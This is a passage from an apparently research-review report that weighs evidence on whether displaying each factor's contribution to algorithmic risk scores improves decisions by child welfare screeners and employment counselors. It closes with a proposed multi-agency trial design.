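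The researchers then examined 5,728 cases in which the model had predicted a high risk. Counselors with the display were 3.5 percentage points less accurate than counselors without it when college education was not among the top six factors, and about 14 points less accurate when it was. Most of the additional loss came from cases in which they overrode the model. When college education was among the top six factors, overriding the model was associated with accuracy about 16 points lower than keeping its prediction at centers without the display, and about 28 points lower at centers with it.

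Wan and colleagues think that a surprising factor draws attention away from everything else about the person. A counselor who reads that a degree raises the risk may start disputing that statement and forget that the candidate is 58 and has been out of work before. This is plausible, but the study did not measure attention. The display may also have made matters worse because, for a high-risk prediction, it listed only factors that raised the risk. Counselors, unlike Sibyl's screeners, could not also see the factors that lowered it.

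The result is less certain than one would expect from the number of cases. Each group had only three centers, so differences between local job markets, particularly in graduates' prospects, could look like an effect of the display. The pandemic began halfway through the experiment and changed who could find work. The counselors' decisions could also affect the outcomes, because someone they rate as high risk may get more help and find a job sooner, which makes a correct rating look wrong.

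In *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) also used this experiment to study cases where the displayed factors matched the counselors' own beliefs. They took those beliefs to be the seven factors that best predicted the counselors' final ratings, and compared cases in which at least four of the displayed factors were among the seven with cases in which none were. The difference in confidence between the two groups of cases was 0.28 points larger, on a five-point scale, at centers with the display.

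Counselors made their final ratings after seeing the model's, so the seven factors partly reflect the model's reasoning. Still, the pattern matches what screeners in Larimer County wrote about their trust in their tool, which came mostly from agreeing with it. The pattern also suggests, as the screeners' answers could not, that when two people have equally high predicted risks, a counselor may be more confident about one of them only because the listed reasons are familiar. If the agency has one training place left, that person may get it.

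### Noticing unfair predictions

Some people want factor contributions less for accuracy than to reveal when a model treats a group unfairly. The evidence that contributions do this is mostly about perception. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Dodge and colleagues in which people judged fair and unfair models. Explanations of single predictions that highlighted an unfair factor alarmed people more than a general description of the model did. People were most alarmed when they saw only the few factors that would have reversed the prediction if they had been different, and less alarmed by a list of every factor's contribution.

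A reader can react to race in a list of factors only if the list includes it. The developers of the Colorado model removed the factors related to race, so any remaining unfairness would come through other factors, such as public benefits, whose bars are not labeled as related to race. Race can look unimportant even when a model uses it. Wan and colleagues point out that if a model also contains several factors that depend on race, part of race's contribution can be assigned to them, which moves race down the list. If the display has only six or ten rows, race may not appear at all.

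A screener cannot detect some kinds of unfairness by reading one child's bars. If a model overestimates risk for one group of families more often than for another, an agency has to audit thousands of predictions and outcomes to find the pattern.

Readers can also introduce unfairness. Participants who saw risk scores for defendants and borrowers showed additional bias in their decisions and became more averse to risk, according to *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, NeurIPS's summary of a talk on experiments by Chen and Green. A fair model can therefore lead to unfair decisions if people respond to its scores differently for different groups. Showing each factor's contribution might reduce this problem by making clear that a score has ordinary causes, or increase it by giving people a reason to act on some scores and dismiss others. An experiment would have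 to compare decisions about each group with and without the contribution bars, not just collect ratings of fairness.

### Why contributions have so little effect

People may be ignoring the contributions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of their participants did, and Amarasinghe and colleagues think the fraud analysts got better at ignoring them over time. But the analysts' confidence fell when the factors were nonsense, so they must have read them. In the apartment-price experiments, participants who saw the two-factor model's coefficients used them to guess its predictions. The counselors' decisions got worse when one particular factor appeared. Getting people to pay more attention to the contributions would probably not be enough, and it might have done more harm in the counselors' case.

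A better explanation is that contributions seldom reveal a model's mistakes. They describe how the model reached its answer, and it usually reaches wrong answers in the same way as right ones. For the apartment with three bathrooms, the model used a sound price for a bathroom but did not compare the number of bathrooms with the number of bedrooms. A list of each factor's separate effect does not show that omission. A short note that the apartment was unusual helped more than all the coefficients.

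Contributions also help less when people and the model find the same cases difficult. Zhang and colleagues found that people were least accurate on the cases where the model was least confident, so even those who knew when to doubt the model had no better answer than its prediction. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the fraud model had learned the same signals that experienced analysts already look for. If so, the contributions would have given the analysts no new information.

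The experiments may also be too artificial to show a benefit that exists in real work. Guessing a stranger's income for a few cents' bonus is very different from deciding whether to investigate a family, and the fraud experiments show how much an unrealistic mix of cases can change the results. But if artificiality were the reason, a benefit should have appeared as the experiments became more realistic. Instead, contributions did not improve the analysts' accuracy and may have reduced the counselors'.

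Unlike most participants, screeners know important things that the model does not. Zhang and colleagues tried to imitate this by removing marital status from the model and telling participants that only they could see it. This made no clear difference, but removing marital status had lowered the model's accuracy only from 84 to 83 percent, so the extra information was of very little use. The allegation in a child protection referral is probably much more useful.

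The counselors came closest to this situation, because they had talked to the candidates. Even without the display, when college education was not among the main factors, overriding a high-risk prediction was associated with a loss in accuracy of about 43 points. The pandemic may have made pessimistic predictions come true more often than usual. If that does not explain the loss, what the counselors learned in person was a much worse guide than they thought, and a list of the factors behind the prediction gave them no way to find that out. Wan and colleagues recommend giving counselors feedback on whether their earlier assessments were right, which these counselors did not receive.

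## How workers account for a score shown without reasons

Screeners in Douglas County and Allegheny County see a risk score but no list of the factors behind it, so they guess at the reasons. Researchers have recorded many of these guesses and checked some against the models. Workers use the guesses to decide how seriously to take a score, so a display of each factor's contribution would have to correct the wrong guesses to be of much use.

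### Team meetings in Douglas County

Eiermann and colleagues analyzed transcripts of team meetings held soon after Douglas County introduced its score. The county was running a randomized trial in which only some teams could look up the score. The county recorded 52 meetings on video, and the 41 recordings that saved properly cover 207 referrals. The researchers sorted the caseworkers' remarks into themes, repeated the analysis independently, and tested whether decisions followed the scores.

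All caseworkers had three hours of training, which covered which records the score came from and made clear that they did not have to act on the score. Teams with access were to open the score only after reaching a preliminary decision. This keeps the score from influencing the first discussion, but it also means that a team already has a position to defend when it sees the score.

The study does not report how many of the 207 referrals had a score, so we cannot tell how often teams reacted in each way. Even when teams had access to scores, some referrals had none, because the software ran once a day and never scored calls that came in after 5 p.m. Caseworkers knew that researchers would study the recordings, which may have made them more careful to follow the procedure.

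### Accepting, ignoring and explaining away

Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned a score that supported the team's decision. When a low score followed a decision to screen out a referral, one caseworker said it "sounds about right," and the team moved on. But a score that matches a decision is not always evidence that the decision was right. A family new to the county, for example, may score low because its records are nearly empty.

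Scores in the middle of the scale frustrated caseworkers. One team that could not decide about a complicated referral looked up the score, an 8, and learned nothing from it. Another caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant. These workers seem to have read the midpoint of the scale as even odds. At the time, the chance of removal within two years was below 5 percent for every score under 9, and only 35 percent for a score of 20.

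The removal rates were on the same screen as the score, but the caseworkers discussed only the score. No team used the rates to set a threshold above which it would normally investigate. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that caseworkers overlooked the rates because the score was more prominent, or that the rates differed too little in the middle of the scale to seem useful.

Teams talked most about scores that surprised them. They often guessed the score before opening it, but a surprising score could have little effect on their judgment. In one case, a caseworker guessed 8 and the score was 15. Someone asked about the family's history, a colleague said it was not too bad, and the caseworker decided to "stick with 8."

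Caseworkers usually attributed such differences to weaknesses they perceived in the tool. Many thought it gave too much weight to the past. One team screened out a referral with a score of 19 because the earlier concerns were old and the agency had already investigated them. Others blamed a particular factor. When parents had reportedly been sober for two weeks, the team thought the score was too high "probably because of the alcohol." Caseworkers also believed that the tool was especially sensitive to allegations of sexual abuse and of abuse of young children, and two discussions centered on the idea that a death in the family should produce a high score.

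The remaining explanations were about context. Caseworkers justified four decisions to screen out by saying that the family was already in touch with social workers or that a parent already had a referral to a substance abuse counselor. In another case, they thought the score reflected old allegations against a biological parent the child did not stay with overnight, while the new concern was about a stepparent.

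Caseworkers often expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the model did not use parents' court records. The teams looked at those records themselves, alongside the family's child welfare history, and called both "priors." They seem to have assumed that the model used everything they had just read.

### Decisions that did not follow the score

If teams explain away the scores they disagree with, high scores may not lead to more investigations. Eiermann and colleagues tested this with a logistic regression of the decision to investigate on the score. Each additional point multiplied the odds of an investigation by about 0.98, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change (coefficient −0.02, standard error 0.04, p = 0.72).

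This estimate is not very precise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.10 to +0.06 per point. At the upper end, the odds of being investigated would be three times as high for a referral with a score of 20 as for one with a score of 1.

The regression also cannot show whether teams ignored the score. Teams that never saw it would still have made decisions that matched it if they had worried about the same families that the model rated as high risk. The lack of any association therefore suggests that the teams worried about other families, which is plausible because the model uses a family's history and the teams gave great weight to the new allegation. Isolating the effect of seeing the score requires comparing teams that had it with teams that did not, as the county's trial did.

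The transcripts are better evidence on this point because they record what teams did after they opened the score. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the outcome. In one, the team had decided to screen out a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker returned to the child's lacerations, which might have come from scratching, though abuse was still possible. In the other, the team had decided to screen out a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker felt uncomfortable with that decision. The team wrote to the colleagues handling the open referral and proposed investigating both reports together.

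In both cases, a high score made the team reconsider an allegation it had been ready to dismiss. The quoted discussions were about the allegation and the child's situation, not why the score was high. The study does not follow the children, so it cannot show whether either change was right.

### What Allegheny County workers believed

After about five years with their tool, workers in Allegheny County were still guessing at the reasons for its scores. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors and watched most of them work. The researchers observed screeners taking 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation with the tool, and two supervisors making 14 decisions.

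The county publishes detailed reports about the model but told its own workers little about it, because the designers feared that workers would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. Workers found other ways to learn. They bet on scores before running the tool and discussed surprising ones across the office. Some ran the tool without a relative, then added the relative and ran it again. This is a sensible test, but adding a person changes many factors at once, so a worker cannot tell which of them changed the score.

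Because the model's weights were public, Kawakami and colleagues could compare workers' beliefs with them.

| What workers believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| More past referrals raise the score | They did |
| Younger alleged victims raise the score | They largely did |
| More people on the referral raise the score | More parents, victims and alleged perpetrators did, but more children lowered it |
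| A family's use of public services raises the score | Substance abuse treatment raised it slightly and treatment for neurotic disorders lowered it slightly; the model had not used welfare records since November 2018 |
| The type of allegation has little or no effect (some workers) | The model had used broad categories of allegation since 2018 |

The workers had learned a good deal from experience, but they tended to turn a partly correct pattern into a general rule. One screener told the researchers that the allegation had no effect on the score. The screener then added allegations of neglect and caregiver substance abuse to a truancy case, reran the tool and saw the score rise. A supervisor had seen a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change to the inputs. Such surprises led some workers to think the tool was unreliable.

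Workers' beliefs about the score also affected what they entered. One worker held back when recording types of allegation, to avoid raising the score unfairly. Withholding the reasons for the score had not prevented the behavior the designers feared, and workers who adjusted the inputs were guessing at the effect. Bars would let workers adjust the inputs more accurately, which is a reason not to show the bars, at least where workers enter some of the factors by hand.

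As in Douglas County, workers had trouble with the middle of the scale and generally disregarded scores from about 10 to 14. Unlike the Douglas County teams, they described pressure to follow high scores. An analytics team discussed at monthly meetings how often workers overrode mandatory screen-ins, and some workers said they occasionally agreed with a score against their own judgment. One screener said the score had never changed their recommendation, then changed one from screen out to screen in while a researcher was watching. The score was not high enough to make the screen-in mandatory. A screener who follows a score because of pressure will not necessarily decide differently after seeing the factors.

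Workers who seem to be explaining away a score may sometimes be using good judgment. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), the GroupLens research group's summary of its study in Allegheny County, quotes a worker who said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today." It reports that workers reduced the racial disparities in the tool's recommendations. But a smaller disparity does not show that the worker was right about a particular parent, and neither the Douglas County transcripts nor the Allegheny interviews could establish that.

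### Two and a half years of wrong scores

Many Allegheny scores were wrong because of a software fault. When the county introduced its tool in August 2016, the fault made it misread some of a family's records, usually by replacing a count or a "yes" with zero. A family with six past referrals could be scored as if it had none. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that the fault lasted until February 2019. Call screeners did not know about it, but they could see the correct records in the county's database.

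*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this fault to study whether workers follow wrong scores. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' summary, screening decisions matched the correct scores better than the displayed ones. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova later published a fuller analysis under the same main title, which compared the displayed and recalculated scores for 10,946 referrals from August 2016 to December 2017.

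| Displayed score | Referrals | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Too low | 5,836 | 53% |
| Correct | 2,458 | 22% |
| Too high | 2,652 | 24% |

Most errors were small, and only about 10 percent of scores were off by more than five points. Some differences had a harmless cause, such as a change in who counted as the alleged perpetrator between the call and the recalculation.

The errors mattered because a high enough risk of removal triggered a mandatory screen-in, which only a supervisor could override. Of the 2,849 referrals that should have been flagged for mandatory screen-in, 1,958 were not. Workers screened in about the same share of the referrals missing the flag as of those that had it. They were not ignoring the tool, since after its introduction the share of these highest-risk referrals that they screened in rose from 65 to 77 percent, while the share for other referrals fell from 61 to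 49 percent.

Fogliato and colleagues compared referrals with the same correct score, taking into account the type of allegation, the month and the worker. When the displayed score was too low, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high as when it was correct. The investigated families also had about 2.8 times the odds of receiving services or having an old case reopened, which suggests the investigations were justified.

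Workers probably investigated families with wrongly low scores more often because the fault did not affect families at random. It erased parts of families' histories, so it mostly lowered the scores of families with a history to erase, and these may have been at higher risk than other families with the same correct score. The comparison is good evidence that workers used information other than the displayed score. The low scores may still have done harm, because workers might have investigated even more of these families if they had seen the correct scores.

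Workers may have been less successful at resisting scores that were too high. In 41 referrals, the tool mistakenly displayed a mandatory flag. Workers screened these in more often than similar referrals without the flag, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. The sample is too small for a firm conclusion, but the pattern makes sense. A screener could add an investigation on her own judgment but needed a supervisor's approval to cancel a mandatory one.

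Fogliato and colleagues wondered whether workers could compensate only because many had learned the job before the tool existed. Cheng and Chouldechova compared 11 screeners who had handled at least 300 referrals before and at least 300 after the tool was introduced with 16 who had started later, and with temporary staff. They found no evidence that experience affected how well workers compensated, although the newer workers' decisions followed the scores more closely. With so few screeners, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

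The workers did all this without a list of factors. They had the caller's account, the correct records and more time than a Colorado team, since a call and its report took 25 to 35 minutes. They corrected individual decisions but did not discover that the tool was broken. Workers who expect an occasional odd score have no particular reason to report one. Workers who later spoke to Kawakami and colleagues had also become reluctant to question scores, because the replies mostly explained why the score was right.

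### Would a list of factors have exposed the fault?

Fogliato and colleagues think workers might have noticed the fault if the tool had displayed the factor values. They also warn that workers might have trusted those values and stopped checking the original records, which would have removed the safeguard that worked.

The invented model from the worked example shows that both could happen with the same display. Suppose a child has six past referrals and one past placement, and the software reads both counts as zero.

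| Factor | Correct value and bar | Faulty value and bar | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Past referrals | 6, +0.30 | 0, −0.60 | 0.90 |
| Past placement | Yes, +1.08 | No, −0.12 | 1.20 |

The first error would be easy to see because the display would list "past referrals: 0" as a fairly strong protective factor, and a screener who had just read six reports would know that this was wrong. The second error lowers the score more but has a much shorter bar. In a model with hundreds of factors, that bar could easily fall outside the ten that a screen shows by default, so the screener would see no sign that the placement was missing.

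A display could avoid this by always listing a few basic facts, such as past referrals and placements, even when their bars are short. Screeners could then check these facts against the records before looking at the score. For this check, they would need only the values the model received, not the bars.

### Which guesses would bars correct?

None of these studies gave workers a contribution display, so we can only infer how one would affect their guesses. The workers expected reasons to help. One Allegheny screener told Kawakami and colleagues that knowing more about how the tool reached a score would make them pay more attention to it. The table gives the likely effect on each kind of guess.

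| Guess | Was it right? | Likely effect of bars |
|---|---|---|
| A long history raised the score | Often | Confirm it, and make the score easier to dismiss as old news |
| A parent's court record raised the score (Douglas County) | No | Leave it alone, unless the screen also lists what the model does not use |
| Alcohol raised the score (Douglas County) | Unknown | Correct or confirm it only if alcohol has its own factor |
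| The model lacks important context | Often | Leave it alone, or show how much a disputed record matters |
| A middling score is neutral | No | Leave it alone |
| A larger family raises the score (Allegheny County) | Partly | Correct it for some families and cause confusion for others |

Teams most often guessed, with good reason, that the household's child welfare history explained the score. That history supplies most of the model's predictive power in Larimer County, and *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports the same for a similar model in a large western county. Bars would be most useful when this guess is wrong. The team that expected an 8 and got a 15 had already ruled out a serious history, so it might have learned from seeing what else had raised the score.

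A long bar for past referrals would probably have made the team more comfortable screening out the referral that scored 19, because it would have confirmed that the score came from events the agency had already investigated. It would not have improved their argument, though. The high removal rate at 19 was calculated from families that included others with long histories, many of whom the agency had presumably investigated before. The age of the concerns is therefore not enough to show that the rate does not apply to this family.

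Mistakenly believing that the score uses parents' court records affects how a team combines it with its own knowledge. A high score that came from other records may be a separate reason for concern, but a team that has just read a father's criminal record and believes it also produced the score will think the score adds nothing. The mistake can also make a low score too reassuring. One caseworker thought a score was low because the only past event was a drunk-driving charge, but the model had not used the charge at all. A list of ten factors would not correct either belief, because a reader cannot tell whether a missing factor is unimportant or was never in the model. The sentence "This score does not use parents' court records" would correct both.

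It is unknown whether alcohol raised the score in the case of the newly sober parents. The model could not have used the new report, but it might have used earlier records related to alcohol. If the display had a bar for those records, the team could see how much they mattered. If it had none, the team could no longer have used alcohol to explain away the score, but that might have been unfair. LASSO drops many overlapping factors, so a family's history of drinking could still raise the score through another factor, such as past referrals for neglect. LASSO might also drop a death in the family because such deaths are rare, even if one matters greatly when it occurs. Caseworkers who saw no bar for it would probably conclude that the tool was broken.

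Workers could use the bars to check some claims about context. If a team thinks old allegations against an absent parent have inflated a score, a short bar for that parent's history would show that they had not. A long bar would support the team's view, but to find the score without those allegations, the team would have to remove the parent and run the model again, as the Allegheny workers did. Workers could not use the bars to check whether a family already gets enough help from a counselor, because that depends on facts the model does not use.

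Teams that saw a score of 8 or 12 already had the useful information, the removal rate, but did not discuss it. Factor-by-factor bars would divide the same score into reasons for and against concern, so an undecided team could find support for either decision. Stating the rate in words next to the score, for example "fewer than 5 in 100 children with this score are later removed," would address the misunderstanding more directly.

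Factor-by-factor explanations might correct the Allegheny belief that more people in a family mean a higher score, but create another wrong belief. More children lowered the score, so a family with more children than average would have a blue bar, which contradicts the original belief. A family with fewer children than average would have a red bar, and a worker who saw "number of children: 1" listed as a risk factor might conclude that having an only child is dangerous.

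Teams looked for reasons mainly when they disagreed with a score, so they would probably consult the list of factors mainly then too, often to justify a decision they had already made. With the list, the two Douglas County decisions that changed might have stayed the same. If the team that saw a score of 16 had been able to attribute it to old benefits records, it might not have looked at the lacerations again. An agency that wants a surprising score to prompt a second look could ask teams to reread the allegation before they open the list.

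## Trials of risk scores in working agencies

Several studies have tested risk scores on real decisions about children, and some randomized when workers could see the score. Judging by the researchers' descriptions of the screens, workers saw a score, sometimes with the removal rate for that score, but no factors. The studies therefore show what a score can do without a display of each factor's contribution, and an agency should judge such a display by what it adds to the score alone.

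| County | What workers saw | When they saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Larimer | Score and removal rates | For randomly chosen families |
| Northampton | Score beside the usual case records | Under random assignment |
| Douglas | Score and removal rates | In randomly chosen team meetings |
| A large western county | Score | In morning meetings only |
| Allegheny | Score, or a notice of high or low risk instead | In all neglect cases from August 2016 |

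### The Larimer County trial

Grimon and Mills ran their trial from November 2020 to March 2022. It covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 referrals, and about 170 workers took part in the meetings. When a family first came up, software randomly assigned its score to be shown to teams or hidden, and that assignment stayed the same if someone reported the family again. Teams opened the tool for every family, but it showed no score for families in the control group.

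Teams did not have to look at the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73 percent of the cases where one was available. They also knew what the model predicts and what information it lacks.

Agency records are a poor measure of whether children were safer, because they depend on who makes a report and how the agency responds. Grimon and Mills therefore linked the children to statewide hospital records. They counted six kinds of visits that can be signs of maltreatment, leaving out the first 30 days, when a child might see a doctor because of the investigation. They also rescaled the six counts to give rare and common kinds of visits equal weight, then averaged them into a harm index.

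| Outcome | Average per child without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index (standard deviations) | 0 | −0.050 | 0.046 |
| Urgent or emergency admissions | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Admissions with an injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency room visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Visits related to drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Visits for assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
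| Visits with a diagnosis of maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect. All the estimates show less harm, but most are imprecise. For injuries, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 43 percent to a rise of 2 percent. The estimated fall in injuries was 29 percent in an earlier version of the paper and is 21 percent in the February 2026 version.

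The harm index gives the clearest result, but the researchers had some freedom in choosing it. In September 2022, before the hospital records arrived, they added a detailed list of hospital outcomes to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans for experiments. They did not specify a formula for combining these outcomes. Other ways of combining them gave similar results. The weakest result was for a count of visits with at least one sign of harm, which fell by 13 percent (p = 0.100).

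Much of the improvement seems to have come from a small number of children. In the control group, 1.5 percent of children fell in the worst 1 percent of the harm index, compared with about 0.6 percent of children whose teams could see a score, a difference of roughly 20 children. Grimon and Mills had not planned this comparison in advance. They also base their estimate of public savings on these 20 children, at $62,500 per child, against a cost of about $280,000 for the tool's first two years. The financial case therefore depends on weaker evidence than the main result does.

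The trial found no clear change in how often people reported the children again or the authorities removed them. It was too small to provide much evidence about removals, which affected only about 2 percent of the children.

The score may have reduced racial disparities in investigations. For children with below-median scores, teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children. Teams with the score investigated the two groups at similar rates. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and the smallest group in this comparison had 23 children.

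Gaps in harm between groups, such as between low-income children and others, also appeared to shrink by 50 to 80 percent, but these reductions are not statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which came from misusing a statistical command. The latest version corrects the error.

### Better choices without following the score

Teams with the score investigated about the same share of referrals as teams without it, both overall and at every score level. If the score prevented harm, it must have changed which children they chose to investigate in some other way.

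Random assignment makes it possible to check this, because the two groups of children faced the same danger on average before the teams decided. If screened-out children came to less harm in one group, that group's teams were probably better at recognizing who was safe. The harm index of screened-out children was 0.06 standard deviations lower when teams could see the score, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance. Investigators also found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited in that group, compared with 6 percent in the control group. The investigators did not have the score, so they were probably not just looking harder.

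Grimon and Mills suggest that the score drew workers' attention to information that the model lacks. Because the score summed up a family's records, teams may have spent less time piecing the history together and more on the new allegation. It may also have prompted them to ask what had changed. Suppose two children both score 18, but one now lives with a parent who has stopped drinking, and the other has just moved in with a relative who frightens her. An investigation would probably help the second child more, although the model cannot tell them apart. The agency also often knows high-scoring families well. In the previous year, investigators had visited 30 percent of the children with the highest score, so another visit might have achieved little.

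To look for this shift in attention, the researchers analyzed the notes that teams typed during meetings. They trained BERTopic, a program that groups texts with similar meanings into topics, on notes from about 11,000 referrals. They then used the resulting 131 topics to predict whether a team had been able to see a score. The discussions had changed only slightly. Given one set of notes from a team that could see a score and one from a team that could not, the researchers could use the topics to pick out the team with the score about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

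The topics did not show what had changed, so Grimon and Mills also searched the notes using their own lists of words. With the score, notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to contain words about time, such as "new," "prior" and "immediate" (p = 0.039).

These results fit the proposed mechanism, but they would also fit others. The list of time words covers both the family's present and its past, which the score already summarizes. A team that dismissed a high score as the result of "prior" referrals, as Douglas County teams often did, would raise the count as much as a team that thought harder about the new allegation. The AEA RCT Registry entry had also specifically listed a different question, whether teams became more sensitive to the severity of the current allegation, for example by using words that suggest an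 injury. The published word lists cover urgency but not injuries.

Access to the score mainly helped in difficult cases. About half the children had notes that signaled uncertainty, such as with a question mark or the word "unclear." For them, access lowered the harm index by about 0.10 standard deviations, while it made no difference for the others. The pattern was similar for discussions that lasted at least 15 minutes. If the score helped by freeing up time in these cases, reading a list of ten factors could use up some of that time.

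It is also unclear whether the benefit depended on the particular score teams saw. Opening the tool cannot alone explain the benefit, since teams also opened it for the control group. But seeing any score might have reminded teams to consider the family's history, and Grimon and Mills cannot rule this out. If the reminder produced the benefit, explaining why a child scored 15 rather than 12 would add little.

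### Different effects in other counties

In Northampton County, the score changed decisions more obviously. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) evaluated 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors there decide which cases need closer scrutiny. With the score, more of the children at the highest predicted risk went into foster care or received services, while little changed for children at lower risk. People later made fewer new reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

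The rise in placements does not by itself show that decisions improved. If a score leads supervisors to place high-scoring children in foster care, it will appear to predict placement well even if some of those children would have been safe at home. The fall in new reports is better evidence, but it could also result from the placements themselves, because a child who has left home is less likely to be the subject of another report about that home. Hospital records like those in the Larimer trial would help determine whether decisions improved.

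Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman found less in their Douglas County trial. According to Grimon and Mills, who cite a 2022 version of the results, the score slightly shortened discussions and somewhat changed how often teams investigated. The pandemic disrupted the trial, leaving it too small to detect effects on children. Eiermann and colleagues, including all three of the trial's researchers, call the score's effect on decisions unexpectedly modest.

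Part of the reason may be that the county assigned access by team and day, so a family without a score at one meeting could have one at the next. If half of the meetings had access, only one in eight families with three referrals would never have had a score available. Most families with several referrals would have ended up in both groups, making any lasting effect on children hard to detect. Larimer County avoided this problem by keeping each family in its original group.

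The timing of the score may also matter. Larimer County teams opened it before deliberating, so it could affect what they discussed. Douglas County teams saw it after making a preliminary decision, so it could help only if they changed that decision, and a high score led to this just twice in the transcripts. This could explain why the score seems to have had more effect in Larimer County, although the counties differ in many other ways. It also complicates the case for showing the score late, because waiting may leave too little discussion for the score to improve.

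Haim and Vaithianathan studied a large western county where morning teams could see risk scores but afternoon teams could not, because of a technical limitation. They used about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, each covering one person on one referral. Since the two groups might have made different decisions even before the tool was introduced, the researchers compared how much each group's decisions changed afterward. This design assumes that without the tool, both groups' decisions would have changed by the same amount.

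Morning teams became somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk referrals, and when they did screen a case in, they more often chose a less intrusive response. The score had no such effect on higher-risk referrals. Its effects were strongest in the first months and then faded. Haim and Vaithianathan attribute the fading to the agency's routines and workers' discretion. Another possible cause is that workers applied what they learned from the morning scores in the afternoon, which would shrink the gap between the two groups even though the tool was still influencing decisions.

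Allegheny County provides evidence on racial disparities in a much more diverse population, but without random assignment. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared 79,725 referrals, mainly about neglect, from before and after the county introduced its tool. Before the tool, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral involving a Black child than one involving only White children. That gap narrowed by 3.3 points afterwards. The gap in removals within three months narrowed by about 1.7 points, or nearly half.

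Other changes in the county at the same time could have contributed, although the researchers found no sign that the gap was already narrowing. The effects were concentrated among high-risk referrals. Many of these fell under the county's default screen-in, for which screeners saw a notice instead of a number. The result may therefore be due more to the default than to the information in a score.

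The score changed decisions mainly for high-risk children in Northampton and Allegheny counties and for low-risk children in the western county, while in Larimer County the changes were not concentrated at any particular score. The agencies were making different decisions under different rules, so a display that works in one might not work in another. Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the development of the Larimer and Allegheny tools, is also an author of the western and Allegheny studies and helps lead the research program that includes the Larimer trial. The hospital records in the Larimer trial are valuable partly because neither the agency nor the developers produced them.

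### What a display could add

The Larimer result is the strongest evidence that a score can help without explanations of individual cases. No team had such explanations, so the result does not show whether adding them would have increased or reduced the benefit.

The trial also suggests that following the score more closely would not have helped. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had simply investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favored the model, this rule did no better than teams that had the score and used their own judgment.

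They also looked at children who scored 20 but whom teams had screened out. These children's average harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the control group's average when teams had no access to the score, but only about 0.1 above when they did. The estimate is imprecise (p = 0.070), but it suggests that teams with the score were mostly overriding it for the right children. A display that persuaded them to investigate more of these families would have taken investigators' time and might have prevented little harm.

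Knowing what goes into the model may provide some of the benefit that people expect from explanations. Grimon and Mills think the Larimer tool worked partly because workers understood which information only they had. At the end of the trial, supervisors still correctly recalled that the score summarized a family's history and did not cover every kind of future risk. A worker who knows this can sensibly combine the score with a new allegation without seeing how much each factor contributed to the score.

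The trial did not test this idea, because the same trained workers handled families in both groups. Comparing counties is also inconclusive, since some Douglas County caseworkers misunderstood the model's inputs despite their training.

### How to test the display itself

None of these five studies compared different ways of displaying a score. The trial with employment counselors did, but it involved only six job centers. Grimon and Mills call the presentation of predictions an important subject for future research.

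A useful trial would have to separate several things that a contribution display introduces at once. It shows facts from the family's records, indicates how much each fact affected the score, and puts all this into words. Five versions of the screen would be enough to measure these effects separately:

- No score.
- The score and its removal rate.
- The score, its removal rate, and ten factors in plain language, without bars.
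- The same ten factors in plain language, with bars.
- The same ten factors and bars, in the model's own wording.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Score against no score | The effect of the score |
| Plain factors without bars against the score alone | The effect of seeing the facts |
| Plain factors with bars against plain factors without | The effect of the contributions |
| Bars with plain wording against bars with the model's wording | The effect of the wording |

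To compare factors with and without bars, the trial should list them in a fixed order, such as by category. If software picks the ten factors with the largest contributions and lists them by size, readers can tell which ones matter even without bars. Even with a fixed order, the choice of factors would reveal something about the contributions, so the comparison would measure only the effect of showing their size and direction.

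In an agency that already uses a risk score, a trial could leave out the condition in which teams see no score. Every team would then keep the information it has now, which might ease supervisors' concern about withholding a potentially valuable tool.

The main difficulty is enrolling enough children. Suppose adding bars improves the harm index by 0.025 standard deviations, half the benefit that the Larimer trial estimated for the score itself. With measurements as precise as that trial's, researchers would need about 36,700 children for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between two versions. Larimer County would take 11 years to reach that number, but ten agencies of its size would take 13 months. Testing all four versions that include a score would take the ten agencies about 27 months. Ten federally funded pilots are already planned, so a trial across several agencies is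 plausible.

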